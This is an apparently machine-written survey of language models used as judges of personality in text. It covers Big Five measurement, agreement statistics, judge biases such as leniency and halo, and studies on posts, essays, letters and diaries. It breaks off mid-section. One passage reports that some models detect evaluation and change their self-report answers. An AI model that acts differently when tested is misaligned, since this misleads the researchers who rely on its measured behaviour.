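# Language models as judges of personality in text

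## What it means to judge personality from text

Judging personality from text means estimating someone's character traits from what they have written or said. People can do this with essays, letters or interview transcripts, and psychologists have studied how well they do. Researchers now give the same task to large language models, computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and follow instructions in ordinary language. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates this approach to 2023, when models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came after questionnaires and smaller text-analysis programs.

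A model judge is a language model instructed to rate, classify or compare texts. The texts may come from people or from other language models, since developers give chatbots particular characters and want to know whether these show in the chatbots' writing. Li and colleagues point out that a model can measure a person, simulate a person, or be measured itself, and that each use needs its own standard of evaluation. A model judge is a measuring instrument, and when it reads text by another model, the thing it measures is also a language model. This causes difficulties that do not arise when a psychologist scores an essay.

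### The Big Five

Most of this work describes personality with the Big Five, a set of traits that psychologists found by collecting many human ratings and looking for groups of ratings that rise and fall together (a technique called factor analysis). Openness covers curiosity, imagination and willingness to consider new ideas. Conscientiousness covers self-control, diligence and attention to detail. Extraversion covers energy, assertiveness and sociability, and agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, though some researchers reverse it and report "emotional stability" instead. Each trait is a continuous scale, so a person is more or less extraverted rather than an extravert type. A related model, HEXACO, adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, and has emotionality roughly in place of neuroticism.

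The Big Five traits summarise how people differ, and language models may not differ in the same ways. For this reason, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decline to score models on them in *Your LLM, Your Style*. The objection is weaker when the question is how a text comes across to readers, because a reader can call a chatbot's reply warm or anxious without assuming anything about the structure of the program that produced it.

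### Self-report and observer rating

Researchers usually measure the Big Five by self-report. People mark how far they agree with short statements about themselves, and researchers average the answers into a score for each trait. An observer rating is a trait score given by somebody else, such as a friend, a teacher or a stranger who has read a few pages of the person's writing.

Liu and colleagues write that self-report assumes that people know themselves reasonably well and want their answers to match how they act, and that the scores predict real behaviour. Long-term studies of the Big Five support the second assumption for outcomes such as mortality, divorce and career attainment. Scores are much more weakly related to particular acts. Across areas such as self-control and risk preference, questionnaires and behavioural tests of the same trait correlate at only about 0 to .20, where 1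 is perfect agreement.

Observers' ratings of people also match those people's self-ratings less closely than one might expect. In the video interviews collected for *AVI-Personality* (2026), the highest correlations between people's questionnaire scores and the average observer rating were .38 for extraversion and .37 for emotionality when the interviewers asked general questions. Questions designed to bring out a particular trait raised agreement for most of the targeted traits, so agreement depends partly on what the text or interview gives people a chance to show. *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* notes that a person giving an open answer selects and narrates in response to one situation, whereas a person filling in a questionnaire summarizes across many.

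Readers' ratings differ from authors' self-reports partly because each has access to different information. Simine Vazire's self–other knowledge asymmetry model, the starting point of *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, divides personality into what both the self and others know, what only others know, what only the self knows, and what nobody knows. Others judge talkativeness well because it is easy to observe. People are often better judges of their own less visible qualities, and *An English list of trait words* describes this pattern and its consequences for choosing raters. A correlation of .4 between a reader's ratings and an author's self-report can therefore be respectable, and one of .9 would be suspiciously high.

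### Recognition and perception

"Judging personality from text" can mean either of two tasks, which need different evidence. *A Survey of Personality Computing* (Vinciarelli and Mohammadi, 2014) calls them personality recognition and personality perception. Recognition means inferring a person's true traits from behaviour, while perception means inferring the traits that other people attribute to that person.

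Researchers check a judge's ratings against an independent measure, called the criterion, which differs between recognition and perception. For recognition, the criterion is normally the author's self-report. For perception, it is a set of human ratings of the same text. For example, a shy man who writes exuberant posts online might score low on extraversion in a questionnaire, while his readers rate him high. A judge that rates the posts as highly extraverted would then match the perception criterion but not the recognition one.

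Neither criterion is a perfect measure of personality. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) defines the apparent personality of a person on video as dependent on the observer, so a different panel of raters may give a different "right" answer. Self-report has the weaknesses already described. The psychologist David Funder, quoted in *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions*, recommends gathering as many criteria as possible: agreement with the person's own account, agreement among observers, and successful prediction of behaviour.

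*A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) applied both criteria to the same small sets of statements in one experiment. Among 49 annotators, ChatGPT 3.5 ranked 20th for how often it agreed with the others, with a pairwise agreement of .45 against an average of .43, so by the standard of perception it did about as well as a typical human reader. Its judgments matched the writers' test scores 55% of the time. The 55% figure is difficult to interpret alone, since a judge that always answered "average" would also do fairly well if most of the writers were average. Matching a typical human reader is also a low bar here, because the human annotators had little to go on and barely agreed with one another.

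### When the author is a model

Perception can be tested the same way whether the author is a human or a model. Researchers ask people to rate the text and compare the judge's ratings with theirs. Recognition is harder to test when the author is a model, because it is unclear what would count as the model's true personality.

Liu and colleagues argue that a model's own questionnaire answers are not a sound measure of its personality, because some models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their answers, and because training makes a model's self-description more stable without making its behaviour match. When they compared several models' questionnaire answers with the same models' choices in concrete scenarios, the two differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*,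 found a mean correlation of only .09 between models' self-reports and human ratings of their replies, even though he had written the questionnaire specifically for language models.

Another candidate is the personality that a researcher assigned in the prompt, the instructions a model receives before it writes. This is useful for testing whether an instruction had an effect, but the text may not show the assigned personality. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) told a model to be curious and imaginative and had it play a chat partner, a shop assistant or a customer. The role accounted for more of the variation in rated openness than the personality instruction did.

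A third possibility is to observe the model's behaviour in many situations and treat the pattern as its character. Liu and colleagues did this with 3,200 scenarios and found that profiles were stable within one kind of task, where those from two halves of the scenarios correlated at .93. Profiles from different kinds of task correlated at .76 on average, and at .37 for some pairings. A model that looks cautious when it describes its own choices may look less cautious when it carries out a job. These profiles measure real tendencies, but they depend on the setting, and in most of the scenarios the model chooses between two prepared options, which is quite different from writing freely.

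It is therefore safer to speak of trait expression, the degree to which a text shows a trait, regardless of its author's personality. Nagao and colleagues likewise present their scores as estimates of the personality a reader would perceive.

### What a model judge does

One study is a good example of how such a judge works because it published the full instructions. Two copies of GPT-5.2 held a ten-turn conversation. One of them, the target, had a role and, in most conditions, a personality or an expressive style as well. The judge, a different model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), received the whole conversation with an instruction to rate only the target.

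The judge applies a rubric, which consists of written instructions, definitions and a scale. Nagao and colleagues defined each trait in a few words, such as "sociable, energetic, assertive" for extraversion. They told the judge to evaluate observed behaviour and not to assume a background personality. Their scale ran from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

The judge then returned a score and a short reason for each trait in a fixed format that a program could read. The researchers generated 20 conversations for every combination of personality, role and style, and averaged the 20 scores. Six personality conditions, three roles and three styles made 1,080 conversations in English, and the researchers repeated this in Japanese.

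Decisions at each of these steps can shift the result. The rubric counts politeness towards agreeableness and structured replies towards conscientiousness, so the polished manner of a modern chatbot may raise both scores before any personality instruction takes effect. The instructions tell the judge to choose 3 when the evidence is weak, so a 3 can mean either "moderate" or "unclear", and the data don't distinguish a text with no sign of a trait from one that shows a middling amount of it. Averaging over 20 conversations reduces chance variation but not an error that affects all 20 in the same direction.

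Other researchers ask the judge to sort texts into categories, or to say which of two texts shows more of a trait.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers most often measure how well two sets of ratings match with the Pearson correlation, written r. It runs from −1 to 1 and describes whether the scores rise and fall together in a straight line. When Nagao and colleagues had a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rate the English conversations, its scores correlated with the first judge's at .90 for neuroticism and .50 for agreeableness.

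The two judges' agreeableness scores had a low correlation, probably because nearly all the conversations were agreeable. When texts hardly differ, small disagreements are enough to change their ranking, which lowers the correlation. The judges' average scores for each condition were closer on agreeableness than on openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, typically differing by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

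The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of variation in a set of ratings that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or random noise. Researchers use it mainly when several raters use the same scale. Contreras reports values between .18 and .43 for individual human ratings of model replies, which means that most of the variation in any one person's ratings came from something other than the replies. The ICC has several versions. A rater who consistently scores a point too high lowers the strict version, for absolute agreement, but not the looser version, for consistency.

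For categories, researchers often use kappa, which is agreement after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*The Company You Keep* (2026) examines how language models respond to Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Three people and a model judge labelled the same 55 replies. After the researchers removed three replies on which all three people disagreed, the judge matched the majority label in 82.7% of cases, with a kappa of .768. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about a quarter of cases. Removing the three replies was reasonable because they had no majority label, but it excluded some of the hardest cases, so the result is somewhat flattering. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was only .18 among the human annotators in the ChatGPT 3.5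 experiment.

All of these numbers are limited by reliability, which is how far repeated or parallel measurements of the same thing agree. If human raters barely agree with one another, even an ideal judge cannot correlate highly with them. A formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 estimates what the correlation would be if neither measure contained random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

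In Contreras's results, models' self-reported verbosity (the tendency to add unrequested material) correlated at .40 with human ratings. The questionnaire scores were almost perfectly stable from run to run, but the human ratings had a reliability of .31. Adjusting for this by dividing .40 by the square root of .31 (about .56) raises the correlation to about .71.

The corrected figure describes a hypothetical comparison without noise, but the actual ratings are still noisy. With only 25 models, the confidence interval around the original .40 already ran from −.18 to .70, and dividing by .56 widens it. The formula corrects only for random error, not for systematic faults in the judge. High reliability therefore doesn't prove validity, which is how far a score measures what researchers say it measures.

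### Errors that a correlation hides

Suppose human raters score four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 for extraversion, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two judges rate the same texts.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average | r with humans | ICC (absolute agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | | |
| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.00 | .77 |
| Judge B | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 2.63 | 1.00 | .54 |

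Both judges' scores correlate perfectly with the human scores, but both are inaccurate. Judge A shows leniency, a tendency to score higher than the criterion (the opposite is severity). It scores every text one point too high, so anyone who relied on it would report that the texts are more extraverted than human readers find them. Judge B shows central tendency, a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Its average is nearly right, but it shrinks each one-point difference between texts to a quarter of a point. If the texts came from a model before and after a change in its training, Judge B's scores would show only a quarter of the change that people would notice.

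When the error is this regular, researchers can undo it by subtracting a point from Judge A's scores or stretching Judge B's. They need human ratings to know how much to subtract or stretch. But if Judge B had to answer in whole numbers, rounding would reduce its four scores to at most two values, and no later adjustment could recover the order of all four texts.

Halo is a general impression that spills over into ratings of separate traits, and detecting it requires ratings of at least two traits. Say human raters score four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 for extraversion and 3, 1, 4 and 2 for conscientiousness, so that the two traits are unrelated (r = 0). A judge that forms one overall impression, the average of the two human scores, gives the texts 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 3 for both traits. Its scores correlate at .71 with the human scores for each trait, which makes it look like a good judge, but they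 can't show whether a text is higher in one trait than the other. A researcher who checked each trait separately would miss this, and might conclude that a change to a chatbot had raised both traits when it had raised only one.

Human raters make these errors too. In *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, a study of workplace assessments, more extraverted raters gave their colleagues higher marks, with a correlation of .40. Audits have since measured similar errors in model judges.

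Another problem is circularity, where a judge agrees with whatever researchers check it against because the two share models, data or assumptions. Such agreement is not independent evidence that the judge is right. Two judges that learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes, which is one reason Nagao and colleagues do not count the agreement between Gemini and o3-mini as validation against human judgment. Their design also has a smaller overlap, because the instruction that made the target model extraverted and the judge's definition of extraversion both used the words "assertive" and "energetic". A judge could score well by detecting the researchers' vocabulary in the replies, whether or not human readers would have found the speaker extraverted.

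## Reading people's Big Five traits from social media posts and essays

Several teams have had language models rate people's Big Five traits from their posts, essays and letters, and compared the ratings with those people's self-reports. Most tested the models "zero-shot", giving them instructions and the text but no scored examples.

### Facebook posts

Peters and Matz (2023) ran an early test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*. Their texts came from myPersonality, a Facebook application that ran from 2007 to 2012 and let users take real psychological tests, see their results immediately and donate their profile data to research. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. The average age was 24, and 63% were women.

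In a short prompt, Peters and Matz asked the models to rate the text on the five traits from 1 to 5, consider how personality might show in what people post online, and return only the numbers. The prompt did not define the traits. The models could not take in 200 updates at once, so the researchers submitted the updates in batches of 20 and averaged the scores. They ran everything three times, and the correlations between runs ranged from .73 to .96.

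The scores correlated with people's self-reports at .27 on average for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did best on openness (.33) and worst on conscientiousness (.26), but the differences between traits and between the two models were not statistically significant. Accuracy improved with more posts, though the first 20 gave a large share of the final accuracy. An earlier program trained on Facebook posts by people with known trait scores averaged .37. An off-the-shelf model with a few sentences of instruction therefore came fairly close to a purpose-built system, though neither was very accurate.

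For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had also filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with the self-reports at .30 on average and with GPT-4's ratings at .28. Peters and Matz conclude that the models are on a par with human observers, but the sample is too small to show this, since a correlation of .30 from 68 people has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .07 to .50. For conscientiousness, the models agreed with the friends more than either agreed with the users themselves, which suggests that the models are better at judging how a person comes across to others than how people see themselves.

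*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) reports a similar test with newer models and posts. The researchers recruited 1,214 Italian Facebook users in 2018, most of them aged 18 to 25, and collected each user's activity from the two years before that user filled in a questionnaire. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each person separately for each year. The prompt described the high and low ends of each trait with adjectives and asked for ratings from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated each request ten times.

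Even after averaging over both models and both years, the correlations with self-report ran only from .13 for neuroticism to .23 for extraversion. Correcting for unreliability in the questionnaire raised the range to between .18 for neuroticism and .31 for openness. The correction is large because the questionnaire had just two items per trait, and people's answers to the two often disagreed. It may be too large, since very short questionnaires tend to use items that cover different sides of a trait, and answers to such items differ for reasons other than random error.

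Newer models therefore did not do better than GPT-4 had done on the older posts. Other differences between the two studies would lower the Italian figures. The Italian participants had fewer posts (about 35 in one year and 59 in the other), the questionnaire was much shorter, and the researchers removed any part of the correlation that came from age and sex. If a model guessed a writer's sex from the posts and relied on average differences between men and women, this would raise the correlation in the earlier study but not in the Italian one.

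The models' ratings were far more consistent than accurate. Single runs of Gemini agreed with one another almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations of .90 to .98. The two models' ratings, averaged over both years, correlated with each other at .58 to .83, but both agreed only weakly with the people who wrote the posts. The models may be forming the same impression a human reader would, or they may share the same mistakes. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because no human readers rated the posts.

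### Student essays and X posts

The most widely used collection of longer texts is the essay corpus that the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King published in 1999. Psychology students spent 20 minutes writing down whatever came to mind and filled in a Big Five questionnaire. The version in common use has about 2,470 essays from 1997 to 2004, with a median length of about 700 words.

The trait scores that come with the essays are hard to compare across years. Most users of the corpus work with a yes-or-no label for each trait, which its creators set by comparing each student with that year's average. The same answers could therefore get a "yes" in one year and a "no" in another, and no judge could know the yearly averages from an essay alone. The questionnaire also changed over the years. For *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and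 Catellani (2025) converted the raw answers to a single scale from −0.5 to +0.5, which left 2,347 usable essays.

A May 2024 version of GPT-4o, prompted to act as a social psychologist, scored each essay on that scale. Correlations with self-reports ranged from .24 for agreeableness to .28 for neuroticism. Adding trait descriptions or questionnaire items to the prompt made almost no difference. The model's average neuroticism score was much too high, at .375 compared with −.011 in the self-reports. That gap is nearly twice the standard deviation of the students' own scores and would equal about one and a half points on a scale from 1 to 5. Students who write down whatever crosses their minds may well write about their worries, and a reader who sees only the essay could mistake a passing worry for a lasting trait.

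Piastra and Catellani also had the model score 294 people from up to 100 of their posts each on X (then Twitter), and compared the scores with the people's answers to a ten-item questionnaire. The correlations were .26 for neuroticism and .20 for conscientiousness, but only .13 for extraversion, .09 for agreeableness and −.04 for openness. The model could not tell more open people from less open ones, but its openness scores were still close to the self-reports because nearly everyone reported high openness and the model gave nearly everyone a high score.

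The researchers asked the model how confident it was, but its answers did not indicate how accurate it was. Its average confidence in the openness scores for X posts was .79 out of 1, among the highest for any trait, although those scores were unrelated to the self-reports. When the researchers cut the number of posts, the correlations fell towards zero but the model's confidence fell only slightly, so a user could not tell from it that the text was too short.

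### Sorting people into high and low

Many computer scientists treat the task as classification, in which a model decides only whether a trait is present. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4 and four small open models (Llama 3.1, Phi-3, Mistral and Gemma). They used the essays, the merged Facebook posts of about 250 myPersonality users, and PANDORA, a collection of Reddit posts whose authors have Big Five scores. The PANDORA sample had 14,221 posts by 1,608 people. Half of the posts were no longer than 25 words, so the model often had to judge personality from a sentence or two.

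The main measure was F1, calculated separately for the "high" and "low" classes. For "high", for example, it combines the share of texts the model labels "high" that really are high with the share of all high texts that the model finds. Only 13 of 135 combinations of model, prompt, trait and corpus reached an F1 of .5 on both classes. This is an easy threshold to reach, because coin-flipping would score about .5 on both classes when half the texts belong to each.

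Most combinations did not meet the standard because the models kept giving the same answer. Overall accuracy can hide this problem when that answer is common. A longer prompt with trait descriptions and lists of adjectives fixed some technical failures, such as Phi-3's failure to give a usable answer for over 80% of the essays under the short prompt. The longer prompt also made the models more likely to say that a trait was present. The most balanced result came from Mistral on agreeableness in the Facebook posts, with an F1 of about .6 for both classes. Di Cursi and colleagues report that earlier systems scored .55 to .65 on the essays.

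Four of those five models were small, and all five were old by 2026 standards. *LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026) included newer ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, alongside GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. It compared single Facebook statuses (17 words on average), 226 graduate students' self-introductions on a course forum (89 words), and the essays (672 words). The essays gave the broadest signal across traits, though it was weak. The introductions showed a usable association only for extraversion, and the single statuses gave little stable evidence of any trait.

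Harbison and Goel found that the five models behaved much alike in smaller pilot comparisons, so they ran the full set of essays with GPT-5.4-mini alone. This suggests that newer models are not much better at the task, but both recent models are small, and most of the results come from a single run. Larger models might do better with long texts, but they could hardly do much better with a 17-word status that contains no information about the trait.

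Harbison and Goel also tested what the judgments depended on by removing words about topics and demographic details, while keeping function words (such as "I" and "the"), emotion words and words about thinking. Some associations weakened and others remained. The one for extraversion in the student introductions weakened, which is unsurprising because the forum's template asked students about their hobbies. Separately, they told GPT-4o-mini to justify its labels by the writer's language rather than by the topic. Its explanations shifted towards language but still mentioned topics. The wording of the prompt can change a judge's stated reasons, so those reasons are weak evidence of what its score depends on.

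### Letters from 155 Czech adults

Few of these studies had people read the same texts as the model. *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) did, using letters by 155 people chosen to match the Czech population in gender, age and education. Each participant wrote four letters of around 200 words in Czech: a job application, an invitation to a friend from a holiday, a complaint about housing and an apology. They also completed a 44-item questionnaire about themselves, and someone close to them (the "partner") completed it about them.

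Two trained raters, a 65-year-old woman and a 35-year-old man, then scored all 620 letters for each trait. GPT-3.5 was given the same scales in four versions of the prompt. The researchers sent each letter on its own, asked about one trait at a time, and averaged five answers.

ChatGPT had a lower average error than the two raters on most traits. Depending on the prompt, it correctly identified 84% to 91% of the letters by people who reported high agreeableness, against 66% and 33% for the raters. Derner and colleagues describe its performance as competitive with human raters, but its other results were weaker. It identified at most 15% of the letters by people low in agreeableness, and at most 8% of those by people low in extraversion, where the raters identified 34% and 19%. It also identified no more than 31% of the letters by highly neurotic people, against 60% and 41%. The researchers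 call this a positivity bias, a tendency to rate authors as outgoing, kind, diligent, calm and open-minded.

The bias improves accuracy when most participants describe themselves favourably. For agreeableness, 384 of the 620 letters came from people with high scores, 196 from people in the middle and only 40 from people with low scores, so a judge that always said "high" would be right 62% of the time. ChatGPT's scores also varied less than the self-reports, and a judge that stays close to the middle of the group avoids large errors. Average error therefore reveals little. Calculations from the published figures show that giving every author the sample's mean score would have produced a smaller average error than ChatGPT and both raters on all five traits. For extraversion, the error would have been 1.03 points, against 1.26 for the best version of the prompt.

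This kind of caution does not raise correlations, which were low for both the model and the raters. ChatGPT's correlations passed .2 only for extraversion in the apology, agreeableness in the complaint and conscientiousness in the holiday letter. With five traits, four letters and four prompts, one or two of these could be chance. Derner and colleagues conclude that neither the model nor the raters were very successful by this measure. A page of text written to a set scenario may not contain enough evidence for either to judge personality.

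### Which way the errors go

The studies disagree about which traits the models rate too high or too low.

| Text and judge | Correlation with self-report | Rated too high | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts in English, GPT-4 (Peters and Matz) | .26 to .33 | Neuroticism, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Facebook posts in Italian, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Marengo and colleagues) | .13 to .23 | Extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness |
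| Student essays, GPT-4o (Piastra and Catellani) | .24 to .28 | Neuroticism, openness | Others slightly |
| X posts, GPT-4o (Piastra and Catellani) | −.04 to .26 | Extraversion, neuroticism, openness | None clearly |
| Czech letters, GPT-3.5 (Derner and colleagues) | Mostly under .2 | Extraversion | Neuroticism, with three of four prompts |

Extraversion estimates were too high in four of the five rows, perhaps because posting online or writing to a friend is sociable. Neuroticism estimates were far too high for private, unplanned essays but usually too low for letters to employers and friends, where people have reason to sound composed. The strong effect of roles in Nagao and colleagues' conversations also suggests that the setting affects the estimates. But the models and prompts differed between studies too, so text type is only a likely explanation for these differences.

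Part of each gap may come from the self-reports, because people tend to describe themselves favourably. A model that rates Facebook users as less conscientious than they claim to be is not necessarily wrong. A fixed adjustment cannot correct these gaps, because subtracting from a model's neuroticism scores would improve its ratings of student essays but worsen most of its ratings of Czech letters.

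### What a correlation of .3 means

A correlation of .3 provides very little information about any one person. If the judge's scores and the self-reports both follow a bell curve, someone the judge places one standard deviation above average will, on average, report a score only .3 standard deviations above average. That person has a 62% chance of reporting an above-average score. If the judge rates one of two people higher, that person has the higher self-report about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

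If researchers label people high or low on a trait by splitting both the judge's scores and the self-reports at the median, a correlation of .3 gives about 60% correct labels. Earlier systems had close to that accuracy on the essay corpus, so weak classification accuracy and correlations of about .3 are largely the same finding in different units.

The judge's score barely narrows the range of plausible self-reported scores. On a scale from 1 to 5 where self-reports have a standard deviation of .75, a guess based only on the group average would be within about 1.47 points of the truth 95% of the time. Knowing the judge's score reduces this margin to 1.40. In real data from the Italian study, which used a seven-point scale, the averaged model ratings of conscientiousness were off by an average of 2.01 points, compared with 2.05 for random guesses. Much of that error came from the ratings being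 too low for the group as a whole, but correcting that would not change the weak correlation. These figures support Li and colleagues' view that language models can help as auxiliary instruments but cannot yet replace validated tests when the stakes are high.

A weak judge can still be useful for comparing large groups. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation in extraversion, a judge with a correlation of .3 would show a difference of about .15 standard deviations in its own scores, provided its errors are unrelated to group membership. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about .045, small enough to detect it clearly. With 50 people in each group, the standard error is .2, too large to detect the difference reliably. Even in the large sample, the judge would show the direction of the difference but understate its size.

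The condition about unrelated errors often fails. In the Facebook sample of Peters and Matz, women reported higher agreeableness and neuroticism than men. The models also rated women higher on agreeableness, but their neuroticism ratings did not differ significantly, and they rated women higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. Older users reported more openness than younger ones, but GPT-3.5 rated them as less open. A researcher who used the models to compare these groups would have reported several differences that the questionnaires did not show and missed one that they did. A larger sample would only have made the wrong answers look more certain. The models' ratings correlated with self-reports to a similar degree within each group, so checking accuracy separately for men and women would not have revealed the problem, but comparing the groups' average errors would have.

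### Whether the models had seen the texts before

Some of these corpora are on the public internet, and language models learn from text there. Di Cursi and colleagues, for example, link to a file of the essays on GitHub. If a model saw the essays with their labels during training, it might recall an author's scores instead of inferring them, and its accuracy would be a poor guide to how well it would handle new text.

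There is little sign that the models remember many of the labels, because a model that did would be right far more than 60% of the time. Weaker effects of exposure to the data are harder to rule out. Researchers can obtain the X posts only on request, and correlations were lower for them than for the essays, as one would expect if exposure had helped. But the essay writers also produced more continuous text and mostly completed longer questionnaires, both of which should raise the correlation anyway.

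Psychologists have used the essay corpus since 1999 to work out which words go with which traits. Even a model that has never seen the essays may have read these publications and may apply their findings to the same texts, which would be circular. New texts avoid this problem, so the Czech letters and the student introductions are safer tests. The models' results on them were no better than on the essays, and mostly weaker.

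### Text that a language model has polished

The essays, Facebook posts and X posts all predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Many people now use chatbots to tidy up their writing, which may remove some of the cues a judge would use. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested this on 2,348 of the student essays. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rephrase the essays or correct their grammar, then used classifiers trained on the original essays to predict the writers' traits from the original and edited versions.

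The classifiers' average F1 for personality fell from .658 on the original texts to .602 on the polished versions, where random guessing would have scored .514. Polishing removed a little under 40% of their advantage over chance, even though the rewritten texts kept almost the same meaning. Only some of the cues were lost. For instance, the link between long words and openness was no longer significant after polishing, but the links with swearing and with the word "I" remained.

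The loss was systematic. Polished texts made the classifiers more likely to label an author as high in openness and agreeableness and low in extraversion. Polishing an essay would therefore make an extravert look more introverted but change little for an introvert. If one group polishes its writing more than another, that difference in habit would look like a difference in personality when the groups are compared.

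These classifiers are simpler than model judges and learned from unpolished text, so a judge that has seen plenty of polished writing might do better, though it still could not recover cues that polishing has removed. Accuracy figures from older corpora are probably somewhat optimistic for posts or application letters written today. A judge intended for such texts needs a new check against questionnaires completed by people who write with the same tools.

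## Reading people's traits from spoken thoughts, diaries, interviews and chats

People have less chance to polish their words when they speak than when they write, and a live conversation lets a researcher ask about things that reveal personality. Even so, results from speech and chat vary widely. Some studies report correlations with self-report above .4, higher than most for posts and essays, while others find almost no relationship.

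### Streams of thought and video diaries

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for the method. One group of people recorded whatever was passing through their minds, and another kept daily video diaries. Seven commercial models then scored each speaker on the Big Five. According to the University of Michigan's summary, *Say what’s on your mind*, the study included more than 160 people, and the models had to answer personality questions the way each person would. A judge working this way predicts the speaker's answers instead of directly rating a trait such as extraversion.

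The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as established benchmarks did, or better. These benchmarks included other people's ratings, repeated short surveys during daily life, and programs trained specifically for the task. The models differed in accuracy, and the average of all their scores agreed with the self-reports best. The scores also predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had a mental health diagnosis or had sought treatment.

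*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of the diary sample, applied a similar approach to psychological problems instead of the Big Five. The 108 participants were aged 18 to 40, and about half had a history of mental health treatment. Each day they spent about a minute on video describing the day's most significant event, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. On average, each participant recorded 15 videos of 120 words, or about 1,800 words in total. If Wright and colleagues used the same 108 people, their stream-of-thought group had only a little over 50. In a group of 55, a correlation of .40 has a 95% confidence interval of about .15 to .60.

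Ringwald and colleagues told six models to respond as if they were the participant and to rate five kinds of problem from 0 to 100. Several of these resemble extreme forms of Big Five traits. For example, negative affectivity is close to high neuroticism, and detachment is close to low extraversion. The averaged ratings had a mean correlation of .42 with people's daily self-reports, ranging from .32 to .61 and highest for negative affectivity. They also tracked day-to-day changes within a person, though less closely (.28).

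The daily self-reports covered the same days as the diaries, which makes agreement more likely. Someone going through a divorce will sound distressed on video and report distress in that evening's survey, whatever they are usually like. When Ringwald and colleagues compared the models' ratings with a questionnaire from the start of the study instead, the average correlation fell from .42 to .28. That questionnaire was also a different instrument, so timing may not explain the whole drop. Still, the .28 is more relevant to a researcher who wants to measure a lasting trait.

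The same overlap makes it easier to predict daily emotions and stress, because the diary prompt asked people how they had felt. Clinical interviews at the start of the study are a harder test. The models' ratings correlated with the interviewers' ratings at .54 for negative affectivity, .32 for disinhibition and .28 for detachment. For antagonism (hostility and disregard for others) and anankastia (rigid perfectionism), they correlated below .15, and the participants' own daily reports did no better. The models' antagonism ratings also reflected milder behaviour than the self-reports did. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people do not mention antagonistic behaviour when they talk about their day but will admit to it when asked in a survey.

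### The comparison with friends and family

The University of Michigan's summary opens by suggesting that generative AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but later says that the study did not test the models against the judgments of friends or family. The claim comes from comparing the models' agreement with self-reports in this study to published figures for how well other people's ratings agree with self-reports.

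Ringwald and colleagues found that language models' ratings agreed with people's self-reports at .42. Two earlier reviews put the agreement between people's own reports of psychological problems and other people's reports at .43 to .45. Ringwald and colleagues conclude that the models matched people's self-views as closely as friends, family and skilled clinicians do.

The two sets of figures come from different people who answered different questionnaires. In the diary study, the self-reports were averages of an 81-item survey over about two weeks, which removes much of the random error and allows higher correlations than a single questionnaire would. Agreement with self-report also cannot show who knows a person better, because friends see some things that people do not see in themselves. A fair test would ask friends of the same participants to rate them, then compare the friends' and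 the models' ratings with something other than self-report, such as later behaviour.

### Interviews about stressful experiences

A research group at Kent State University found much weaker agreement in interviews. It has written at least four papers on the same set of interviews, so the papers count as one body of evidence. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, introduced the set of 555 interviews, which came from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. The interviewees included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. They described the previous day and then answered questions about difficult and positive experiences, speaking for up to three minutes each time. In the same session they filled in the BFI-10, a Big Five questionnaire with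 only two items per trait. All four papers analyse the 518 people with complete answers.

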